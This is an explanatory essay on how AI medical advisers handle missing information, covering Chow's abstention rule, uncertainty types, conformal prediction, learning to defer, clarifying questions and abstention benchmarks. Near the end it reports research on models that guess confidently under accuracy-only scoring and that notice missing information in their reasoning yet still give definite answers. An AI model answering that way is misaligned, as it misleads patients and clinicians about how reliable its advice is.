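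### Why the rule answers for all thousand patients

In the example of a thousand patients with identical inputs, the tool gives each a 95% chance of avoiding a bad outcome. With c at 0.1, the threshold is 90%, so the tool answers every time. The expected loss is 50, counting 1 for each bad outcome.

If medication were among its inputs, the tool would give the 50 patients on blood thinners a 60% chance of no bad outcome. It would withhold an answer for all of them, adding 5 to the total. It would still answer for the other 950, with 30 expected errors, so the total would be 35.

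Chow's rule gives an expected loss of 50, the lowest that any rule can reach with the recorded inputs. Withholding the answer for everyone would give 100, and withholding it for a random share would give something between 50 and 100. Changing c doesn't help, because the tool answers everyone if c is above 0.05 and nobody if it is below.

The tool's calibration does not protect patients who take blood thinners, because it holds for the thousand patients as a group and not for those patients separately.

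### Noise that more records will not remove

Researchers often divide uncertainty into *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of each. Nobody can predict whether a fair coin will land on heads or tails, and studying more tosses won't help. Someone who is asked whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure, but a dictionary would settle it.

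The distinction matters mainly when the decision can wait, because a lack of knowledge is then a reason to find out more.

A tool that uses only the nine variables of the Glasgow-Blatchford score can't distinguish the effect of blood thinners from chance. With records of 1,000 patients who have the same readings, a statistician could estimate the risk at between about 3.6% and 6.4%. With 100,000, the range would narrow to between 4.9% and 5.1%. The extra records make the estimate of the average more precise, but no closer to the 40% risk for patients on blood thinners.

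Adding a variable can make ambiguous cases distinguishable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. They conclude that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting, so uncertainty that is aleatoric with one set of inputs may be epistemic with another. They also warn that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. *JUCAL* (2026) also notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that people call irreducible.

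*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) measures the reduction as the information that the new source carries about the outcome, given the sources already in use. We can calculate this for the thousand patients using entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Recording whether patients take blood thinners lowers the average entropy from 0.29 to 0.24 bits per patient, but raises it from 0.29 to 0.97 bits for the 50 who take them. The new variable is useful because it makes the tool much *less* sure about these 50 patients, so the tool can then withhold an answer under Chow's rule.

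### A disputed distinction

Recent work gives several reasons to doubt that a tool could usefully report high aleatoric uncertainty as a hint that a variable might be missing.

Researchers disagree about how to define epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) illustrates this with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how strongly the remaining explanations disagree, which makes it as high as possible here. Others count the remaining explanations, which makes it close to the minimum. The paper also cites experiments in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty ranked inputs almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the two estimates may carry the same information.

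Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data would reduce, conflicts with the usual measure of it. In Young's construction, every training example comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin tosses. In a second region, a hidden bit fixes the label. The standard measure classes all the uncertainty about the second region as epistemic, yet no amount of training data reduces it, while a single observation from the second region removes it. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only a different kind of data would reduce. The warfarin problem is not quite the same, since patients on warfarin are in the data and only the column recording it is missing, but collecting more of the same records wouldn't help there either.

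Young also tested ensembles, a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Developers train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. During training, the measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true value stayed at 0.368. Networks trained on the same nine variables would have a similar problem because, with enough data, they would all settle near 5%.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes starting from the decision instead. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action, and the reducible part as how much a particular piece of new information would lower that loss. For the thousand patients, the expected loss is 50 without the medication list and 35 with it, so the list reduces the loss by 15, or 0.015 per patient. This avoids the argument over names, but someone still has to think of the medication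 list before they can calculate its value.

### When a higher threshold makes a group worse off

Raising the confidence threshold can fail to make the remaining answers safer for groups the model doesn't observe, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They tested models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each containing a misleading pattern. In the chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often had a chest tube, so a model could learn to look for the tube. It would then miss patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be untreated.

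Average accuracy rose in all five collections as the models answered fewer cases. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, withholding answers on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell. In the other three collections, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

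Withholding low-confidence answers can lower accuracy in groups where the model makes many high-confidence mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 cases from one group. It has low confidence in 60 answers, of which 30 are right, and high confidence in the other 40, of which 10 are right. Withholding the low-confidence answers lowers its accuracy in the group from 40% to 25%.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to perform about equally well in every group before any withholding. This training needs group labels, but the finished model doesn't. The models were small by today's standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, although the arithmetic of confident mistakes applies to a model of any size.

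### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal prediction gives a formal guarantee about coverage, in a different sense of the word: how often a set of possible answers contains the true one. It works with almost any model:

1. Set aside n past cases that the model was not trained on.
2. Score each case by how badly the model's prediction fitted the truth, for instance 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label.
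3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as a cut-off, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new case, list every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new case comes from the same population as the old ones, the list contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. A system can give the label when the list has only one and withhold an answer otherwise.

Applied to the thousand patients, the method gives a score of 0.05 to each past patient who did well and 0.95 to each who did badly. Since 95% did well, setting α at 0.1 puts the cut-off at 0.05, and every new patient's list contains only "no bad outcome". The list is right for 95% of patients, above the guaranteed 90%, but for only 60% of those on blood thinners.

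*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that the guarantee holds on average over a population, and that an exact guarantee for each individual is impossible without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes an earlier proof that, with continuous inputs, any method offering such a guarantee must give trivial answers. Even if such a guarantee were possible, it would cover only patients with the same recorded inputs, so it would not help when the relevant fact is unrecorded.

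Small groups are most at risk of a high error rate. If the lists leave out the correct answer for 10% of all patients, they can leave it out for at most 20% of a group that makes up half the population, but they could leave it out for everyone in a group that makes up 5%.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers for 400 people in one study and 658 in another. It reports that coverage fell short for high-risk subgroups in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target. The abstract attributes these shortfalls to bands calibrated on the whole population, but that total is consistent with the paper's coverage table only if it also includes failures of bands calibrated on each subgroup.

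A population-wide band is too narrow for people whose disease is harder to predict. In the first study, a band meant to contain the true values 90% of the time did so at only 82.5% of visits by people with more severe dementia, although there were just 40 such visits. Calibrating on a subgroup alone fails when the subgroup is small, because a band set by the largest of n past errors covers a new case with probability n/(n + 1). With four patients, that is 80%. Among people with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, the separate band had 58% coverage against a target of 95%. Zhong and colleagues raised coverage to 93% by combining several corrections.

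Their repair only works if the data has a column showing who belongs to the subgroup. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends guarantees to groups defined by an unobserved attribute, by giving each case a fractional membership. That could help where a patient's readings give some evidence of whether they take blood thinners. But in this example each of the thousand patients would have the same 5% membership, so the method could not treat any of them differently.

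### How strong the missing fact would have to be

A hospital that can't observe a fact can still ask how large the fact's effect would have to be to change a decision. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) does this for records that lack some outcomes because of past decisions. For example, a bank sees whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Applicants who don't get a loan may differ from those who do in ways that the application form doesn't capture.

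Their method needs an assumption about how large the difference could be. One version assumes that people without loans are at most Γ times as likely to default as people with loans and the same recorded data. If μ is the default rate among those with loans, and π is the share without, then the rate for everyone is at most

μ × (1 + π(Γ − 1))

The formula also works for bleeding patients. Suppose doctors send home three quarters of the patients with certain readings, and 5% of those sent home do badly. Nobody knows how the admitted quarter would have done at home. If their risk would have been at most double, the risk for the whole group is at most 6.25%. For the group's risk to reach 10%, the level at which the hospital stops sending people home, the admitted patients would have to be five times as likely to do badly at home as those sent home. Doctors can judge whether a difference that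 large is believable.

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 loan applications to an Australian bank, about a third of which led to loans. They compared an ordinary credit score with one that allowed for applicants without loans being up to twice as likely to default. If the bank lent only to the safest third, switching scores would change the decision for 10.1% of applicants. The ordinary score was also less accurate for people on lower incomes, and this would hold unless applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default.

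The data cannot reveal the true Γ, but Rambachan and colleagues can sometimes narrow the range of possible values. They might use default on another product, such as a credit card, or compare similar cases that went by chance to stricter and more lenient decision-makers.

These bounds concern the average for everyone with the same inputs, so they do not limit the risk of a small group hidden within it. A simpler calculation does that. If a share q of patients have a fact that multiplies their risk by r, and the average risk is m, then their own risk is

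m × r / (1 + q(r − 1))

With m and q both at 5%, this reaches 10% when r is about 2.1, so a drug that slightly more than doubled the risk would change the advice. If half the patients took the drug, their risk could not pass 10% however much the drug raised it, because it would be only 10% even if they had all the bad outcomes. A study that finds "no significant difference" for blood thinners is reassuring only if it was large enough to rule out a doubling.

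### Passing the case to someone who may know more

Chow's rule charges the same price for every withheld answer, but what happens next depends on who takes over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced *learning to defer*, which trains the model and its rule for passing cases on together. The training loss for each case is

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (person's loss)

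where s is 1 if the model passes the case on. If the person's loss is the same for every case, this reduces to withholding at a fixed cost.

Learning to defer differs from Chow's rule when the person is better at some cases than others. Madras and colleagues describe a model that is poor at detecting an unpigmented form of skin cancer. Chow's rule would pass those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should answer. A model can also learn to pass cases to people even when it is confident, if people have done better on such cases. Learning to defer is therefore more promising for omitted variables than a confidence threshold, and Madras and colleagues explicitly allow the person to have information, Z, that the model lacks.

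But the rule that chooses s uses only X. Suppose a doctor would find the 50 patients on blood thinners and admit them, at the same cost of 0.1 each. The total would be 35 plus the doctor's time. The trained rule would send all thousand patients to the doctor if a review cost less than 0.015 per patient, and none otherwise. The benefit of sending them also depends on doctors asking about medication. Training the rule requires past cases that show how well people decide, and Madras and colleagues had to simulate their decision-makers because real data were hard to obtain.

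A system can also use the person's opinion without handing over the decision. Alur and colleagues have a method for combining expert forecasts with a model, which they extend to free text. A doctor's note could then adjust the estimate within a group of patients the model can't tell apart.

Hidden facts can also distort the comparison between person and model. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, give an example in which half the patients gain 2 points with a treatment and nothing without it, while the other half gain nothing with it and 1 point without it. The records don't show which patients are in which half, but doctors can tell well enough to choose correctly 80% of the time, so their patients gain 1.2 points on average.

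In the records, treated patients gained 1.6 points on average, because doctors mostly treated those who would benefit. An algorithm that applied this average to all patients would recommend treating everybody and predict better results than the doctors', but the actual average gain would be 1.0. Gao and Yin assume a limit on how far facts missing from the records could have shifted the odds of treatment, and compare the doctors' results with the algorithm's worst case under that limit. With a limit of 4, the worst case is 1.0 and the system leaves the decision to the doctors. If the limit is set too low, the system still chooses the algorithm.

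In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system also chooses what extra information to obtain for the person, such as further transaction details for a fraud investigation. It chooses from the original input, before it sees the new information, so it could request a medication list for all thousand patients or for none. Requesting all of them would be worthwhile at less than 0.015 each.

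## Asking for facts the form leaves out

Staff can ask for a medication list only if someone has thought that medication might matter. A language-model adviser can use its general knowledge to suggest asking for the list, but someone still has to provide it.

One procedure has five steps:

1. Read the free text, such as a nurse's note or the user's message, before the form.
2. List the considerations that could change the advice, including any that the text does not mention.
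3. Compare the list with the fields on the form.
4. Ask about the missing consideration that matters most.
5. Give the advice if the reply supports it. If the reply undermines it, or nobody can answer, flag the case and give the reason.

If the note mentions warfarin and the form has no box for it, the adviser can flag the case without asking a question. It needs to ask only when a fact is in neither the note nor the form.

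The text comes first because a model that has just read a form with three fields will probably list variations on those three. That is a guess, but a hospital could check it by trying both orders on the same past cases and counting the omitted facts the model finds with each.

### The pressed refusal, step by step

Take the woman who refuses an operation on her infected leg. The form covers only her capacity, prognosis and stated wishes. Suppose a nurse has also written that she declined surgery this morning, that her son stayed late last night, and that she slept badly. The adviser might produce this list:

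| Consideration | On the form | In the nurse's note | Possible effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she understand that she will probably die without surgery? | Yes, under capacity | No | None, since the form already counts it |
| Is the refusal her own? | No | A hint, in the son's late visit | Staff should wait before acting on it |
| Has pain or tiredness affected her decision? | Partly, under capacity | She slept badly | Staff should ask again after she has rested |
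| Has she refused similar operations before? | No | No | Staff can be more confident in the refusal |

Whether the refusal is her own matters most, because the form's advice depends on it and no field covers it. "Did her son press her to refuse?" would be a poor question, since the nurse may not know and might guess. "Has anyone asked her in private why she is refusing?" is better. Staff can answer it from their own knowledge, and every reply leads somewhere:

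- Someone has asked, and she has said for years that she would never have surgery on her legs. The adviser recommends respecting the refusal.
- Someone has asked, and she said that her family could not cope with her afterwards. The adviser flags the case, because the form has no field for pressure from relatives.
- Nobody has asked. The adviser flags the case and recommends a private conversation before anyone acts on the refusal.

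In the last case the adviser never learns what the son said and doesn't need to. It would ask the same question about a woman with no son at her bedside. If nobody had spoken to her in private either, the adviser would raise a false alarm, and someone would have one short, unnecessary conversation with her.

The procedure is weaker when the son is the one typing, because the adviser can't check his account. The adviser can still tell him that staff should see his mother alone.

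### Picking out the facts that matter

All this assumes that the model lists the right considerations. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested that ability in six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Each model read short moral cases, identified the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion, and named further information that would help.

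For each experiment, 22 members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best of their answers to each case. Nearly 600 other people then compared answers two at a time and chose the better one on each of the five dimensions.

The first experiment used 12 cases from published collections. In one, a technology reviewer has to decide whether to criticise a product that may harm users, at the risk of offending the company that makes it. Whoever writes a case like this has already picked out what matters.

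For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases in neutral language and padded them with irrelevant detail. In one, a volunteer for a cat rescue visits a household that wants to foster a cat. It has rained, a train passes, boxes cover the floor, and the three young children are thin and wear clothes with holes. The volunteer reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and the question is what else he should do. A cat rescue's checklist would have no entry for the state of the children.

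The scores below compare each model with the public's answers. A score of 0 means raters chose the two equally often, +0.33 means they chose the model 58% of the time, and −0.35 means 41%. A dash means no statistically significant difference.

| Model | Relevant features, published cases | Relevant features, new cases | Missing information, published cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | – | +0.17 |
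| o1 | +0.24 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 | – |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | +0.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 | +0.16 |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five dimensions. On the new cases, three models did worse at finding the relevant features, and two of those, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighting them. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching conclusions on these cases. Gemini was the only model that did better than the public at naming missing information, even though it was among the worst at finding the relevant features.

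This suggests that a model following the procedure above may reason well about the son's visit once someone points it out, but miss it in a long note.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The new cases differ from the published ones in more than their irrelevant detail. Most raters in the second experiment lived in Britain, while most in the first lived in North America. GPT-4o may have had an advantage in the comparison because it rewrote the new cases before a philosopher chose the final 12. Raters also often disagreed, with an average of 73% siding with the majority, compared with about 64% expected if eight raters answered by coin toss.

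Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and raters did not prefer their answers to the public's on any dimension. Either philosophers are no better at answering such cases, or untrained raters don't notice when they are. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

Models also missed moral content in a different kind of test. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) had models label Twitter and Reddit posts for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 54% of the Reddit comments that human annotators had labelled as about loyalty and 70% of those about sanctity, compared with 32% of those about care. A mother who gives up an operation for her family's sake is acting partly out of loyalty, so this weakness could matter in her case.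 But the researchers counted a concern as present if any one annotator saw it, so some of the misses are comments where most annotators didn't see the concern either.

### What a question is worth

Even a good list may contain more items than anyone has time to ask about. The value of a question is how much its answer would reduce the expected loss.

Asking all thousand patients with identical inputs about blood thinners prevents 15 bad outcomes, an average of 0.3 for each of the 50 who take them. That is one bad outcome prevented for about every 67 patients asked, so asking everyone is worthwhile as long as 67 questions are less of a burden than one bad outcome.

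That figure assumes perfect replies. If one in five patients on blood thinners forgets to mention them, the question finds 40 patients instead of 50 and saves 12. If 2% of the other 950 also say yes by mistake, perhaps because they confuse the drug with another, the AI withholds answers from 19 patients needlessly, and the saving falls to about 10.7. The question is still worth asking if the burden of asking it is below 0.01 per patient.

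If half the patients took blood thinners, the question would instead help by identifying those who don't. The average risk would be about 22%, so without asking, the tool would withhold its answer from everyone, for a total loss of 100. Asking would let it answer for the 500 patients who don't take the drugs, reducing the loss to about 66.

A question has no value if every possible reply leads to the same advice. There is no point, for example, in asking about warfarin to decide whether to admit a patient who already scores 15. (The doctor will need to know about it for treatment.)

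An adviser can save time by considering the possible replies to a question before asking it. If it would give the same advice after each reply, it should drop the question.

### Questions that could flip a moral verdict

Nobody can work out the downside of the pressed refusal in the same way, because there is no table of outcomes for it. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) offers a substitute by training a model to ask questions whose possible answers would push a moral verdict in opposite directions.

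The paper's example is offering someone a cup of coffee. "Who did you offer it to?" is a good question, because offering coffee to a colleague is kind and offering it to a toddler is irresponsible. "When did you offer it?" is less useful, because few answers would change anyone's mind about whether the offer was right.

The system builds on Delphi, an earlier model that reads a short description of an action and gives probabilities that it is bad, acceptable or good. During training, the system repeats these steps:

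1. It writes a question about a situation.
2. A second model imagines one answer that would strengthen the usual verdict and one that would weaken it.
3. A third model merges each answer into the description.
4. Delphi judges both new descriptions, giving probabilities P and Q.
5. The question earns a reward equal to the distance between P and Q.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

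where M is the average of P and Q, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Measured in bits, it runs from 0 for identical verdicts to 1 for verdicts with nothing in common. Suppose Delphi thinks that coffee for a toddler is 90% likely to be bad and 10% acceptable, and that coffee for a colleague is 90% likely to be good and 10% acceptable. The reward is 0.9. If the answers were "this morning" and "this afternoon", it would be close to 0.

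The researchers started with a model trained on questions that crowdworkers had written for 6,425 situations, and tested the finished system on 500 new situations. People could think of both a supporting answer and a reversing answer for 44% of its questions, compared with 37% for a model that always asked a "why" question and 34% for the same system without the reward. Training with the reward helped, but most questions still fell short of the goal, and always asking "why" did nearly as well. "Why is she refusing?" would be a good question in the leg case too.

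Another version of the system wrote many questions and chose the one whose imagined answers led to the greatest difference between Delphi's two verdicts. Its imagined answers reversed Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for the trained system, but people could find opposing answers to only 35% of its questions. Relying this heavily on Delphi's scores produced questions that affected Delphi's verdicts more than they would affect a person's.

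The reward also doesn't account for how likely each answer is. Yes and no answers to whether the coffee contained poison would lead to opposite verdicts, but asking would waste time in nearly every case. The training penalizes questions unlike the ones people write, which probably limits this problem. An adviser should multiply the difference an answer would make by the chance of getting that answer, as in the calculation for blood thinners.

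Pyatkin and colleagues limited conversations to three rounds, partly because merging the answers into the description worked less well after that. They found that the first two questions could generally bring out the missing facts that mattered most to the verdict.

### Deciding when to ask

A model that can write good questions may still not ask them. To study this, *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns medical exam questions into conversations. The model under test starts with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn, it either gives its final answer or asks a question, which a second model answers from the full patient record.

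Models that had no explicit option to ask questions never did. Giving them the option lowered their accuracy by an average of 11.3% in relative terms. GPT-3.5 got 45.6% of the cases right from the starting facts alone, 42.2% when it could also ask questions, and 55.8% with the whole record. In most cases the models asked nothing, and when they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked about things that were not in the record.

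The model did better when it decided whether to ask and wrote the question in separate steps. In the best version, it first explained which facts it had and which were missing, then rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It did this three times, and the ratings were averaged. If the average was too low, it wrote a question with that explanation in view. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 50.2%, which closed nearly half the gap between its accuracy with the starting facts and with the full record. The abstract reports a 22.3% gain over the basic version, slightly more than these figures imply. Llama 3 70B, a stronger model, gained much less, rising from 58.5% with the starting facts to 60.9%, compared with 84.7% with the full record.

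The explanations helped mainly by improving the questions. In one case the model noted that the patient had listed current medicines but not mentioned liver disease, and then asked about yellowing skin and dark urine. This is some evidence that an adviser should have to write out its list before it asks anything.

Asking for a fixed number of questions worked less well, because accuracy fell when the number was too high. When the researchers removed repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, GPT-3.5 scored 5.7 percentage points higher than the basic version. An advisory AI could also summarise the replies before it reaches a conclusion.

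*ALFA* (2025) later used this set-up to compare question writers, keeping the other steps the same so that any difference in accuracy came from the questions.

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in May 2025, also tests whether models ask for missing context. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), the model replies to the user's last message, and GPT-4.1 then checks the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. A model can therefore earn credit for asking a good question, but the test ends before the model gets an answer.

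In 2025 the best models had doubled their average scores within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* still described their context-seeking as unreliable. By June 2026 OpenAI was reporting better results in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Its physicians compared replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, older models and other physicians, and found that the new model less often failed to ask for needed context than the older models or the physicians did. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, however, and the physicians who wrote replies were responding to a conversation on a screen. They would probably ask more with a patient in front of them. Even so, MediQ's finding that models hardly ever ask is probably out of date.

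### What people leave out and what they ignore

Real people are less helpful than the patients in MediQ, which are programs that answer every question from a complete record. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they normally would at home, most often a search engine or their own knowledge.

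The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and people without the models did better than those using them.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out facts that the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either in reply to a question from the model or without prompting. These users had the whole description in front of them, which a patient at home would not have.

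Better questions would fix only part of this, because an adviser that finds the missing fact still has to get the user to act on it. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly 26 percentage points below their rate when given the full description. The users' own answers included one less often still, by at least another 34 points, because users read correct suggestions and left them out.

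Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with simulated ones. The models scored higher with simulated users, and the results were only weakly related to those with real people. This is a reason to use MediQ's percentages to compare methods and not to predict how a model would do in a clinic. The three models are also old now, and the newest ones may well ask more.

Users seem willing to answer questions. In four studies at Google, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (*Towards Better Health Conversations*, 2025) let people discuss their own health concerns with different versions of a chatbot. In the first study, 8 of 10 participants preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before giving any answer.

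In the second study, only one participant directly answered the chatbot's questions. The chatbot's replies were long, and its questions came sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end. Participants didn't always notice the questions or think they needed an answer, and one thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then built a version that showed the questions in the main column and the answer so far in a separate one. In a test with 130 people, users of this version were much more likely to reply to questions than users of an ordinary chatbot. A hospital's AI adviser should therefore put its question where it is easy to see, and ask one thing at a time.

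The questions also lengthened conversations about symptoms, which averaged 5.0 turns with the questioning version and 3.3 with the ordinary one. Participants rated the questioning version as more helpful and better tailored to them, but in direct comparisons they had no clear preference on efficiency or on which version they would use next time. For most people, the benefit seems to have roughly balanced the extra effort. The study measured satisfaction, not whether the advice was right, so it can't show how many missing facts the extra turns brought in.

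### Details that should not count

An AI that reads everything before the form also takes in irrelevant facts. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, unrelated passages, such as a description of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, in front of moral questions. Many of the models' verdicts changed when they should have stayed the same.

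In cases with a clearly right action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, an unpleasant passage lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose that action by 30 percentage points on average. Compared with a neutral passage, an unpleasant one lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any model, so nearly any irrelevant text would have caused most of Llama's drop. In a set of everyday situations, Gemma 3 4B was 48 points more likely to call the behaviour wrong when given an unpleasant passage.

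Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and the effect grew in two of them. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering made little difference. In one case, it reasoned that a bad experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and used this to predict what the user would do.

Three of the four main models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 showed smaller effects, and Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to larger models. An adviser built on a leading model of late 2026 may be much steadier, but a hospital would want to check this.

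The researchers suggest gathering facts separately from making the decision, and cutting the prompt down to the core facts. The procedure can do this easily, because the adviser can base its final answer on its list and the replies instead of the whole note. The list would include the woman's bad night but leave out the weather.

But cutting details can also remove important ones, as when a program extracts nine readings from a doctor's note and leaves out the warfarin. The adviser should therefore show staff what it left out. It can also run a version of the moral-relevance test by restoring the omitted details one at a time and checking whether its advice changes. A change could mean that the detail matters or that it is a distraction. Staff can't tell which from the model's verdicts alone, so a person has to look at the detail and decide.

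## Training a language model to flag missing information

Developers can prompt a model to look for missing facts, but what it learned in training can make it less likely to follow that instruction. They can also train the model on cases where the right response is to say that something is missing.

### Why models answer anyway

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this teaches models to guess. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40. The other guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores 70 to the first model's 60. A developer who trains or selects models on that score will end up with the one that guesses.

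The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not seen it in training cannot work it out. Similarly, a model cannot work out whether a particular patient takes warfarin without being told.

Penalizing wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and "I don't know" scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). With k at 0, guessing always helps, and with k at 9, the model should be at least 90% sure before it answers. This is Chow's rule again, since with k at 9 a withheld answer scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 10 points less, making withholding a tenth as bad as an error.

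*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes another approach, in which the model states its confidence along with its answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and loses the squared difference between its confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with an even chance of being right therefore earns 0.25 points on average if it states 50% confidence, and zero if it states 100%.

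Both schemes discourage overconfident answers, but like Chow's rule, neither leads the model to treat the 50 patients on blood thinners differently from the other 950.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* to measure how often models decline to answer when they should. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on recent events or are matters of opinion. Others leave out part of the context or don't make clear what the user wants. For example, a user says a vet prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

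The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem counted as abstaining. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers, but close to zero on medical questions from MediQ from which the researchers had deleted everything about the patient.

Larger Llama 3.1 models did no better than smaller ones, with nearly the same average recall at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Two models trained to reason at length before answering abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from, even though they were more accurate on answerable questions. Giving one of them more room to reason raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

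The researchers also tested a model called Tülu after each stage of its training. Learning from example conversations made it more likely to abstain on most kinds of unanswerable question, but much less likely when the context was incomplete. The researchers suspect that the example conversations included few incomplete questions. A later stage, which rewarded answers that software could check, reduced abstention further.

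These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The explanation for the drop may still hold, because a reward for correct final answers provides no incentive to abstain.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

The reasoning models in AbstentionBench often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They used one AI judge to check whether a model's reasoning mentioned the missing information, and another to check whether its final answer abstained. The difference between the two rates is the *detection-to-abstention gap*.

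The tested models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. The researchers then trained two of them with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. "Plain" training rewarded only the final response. In a separate comparison, the researchers skipped this training and told the model to check first whether it had all the information it needed.

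| Model | Method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
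| | Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

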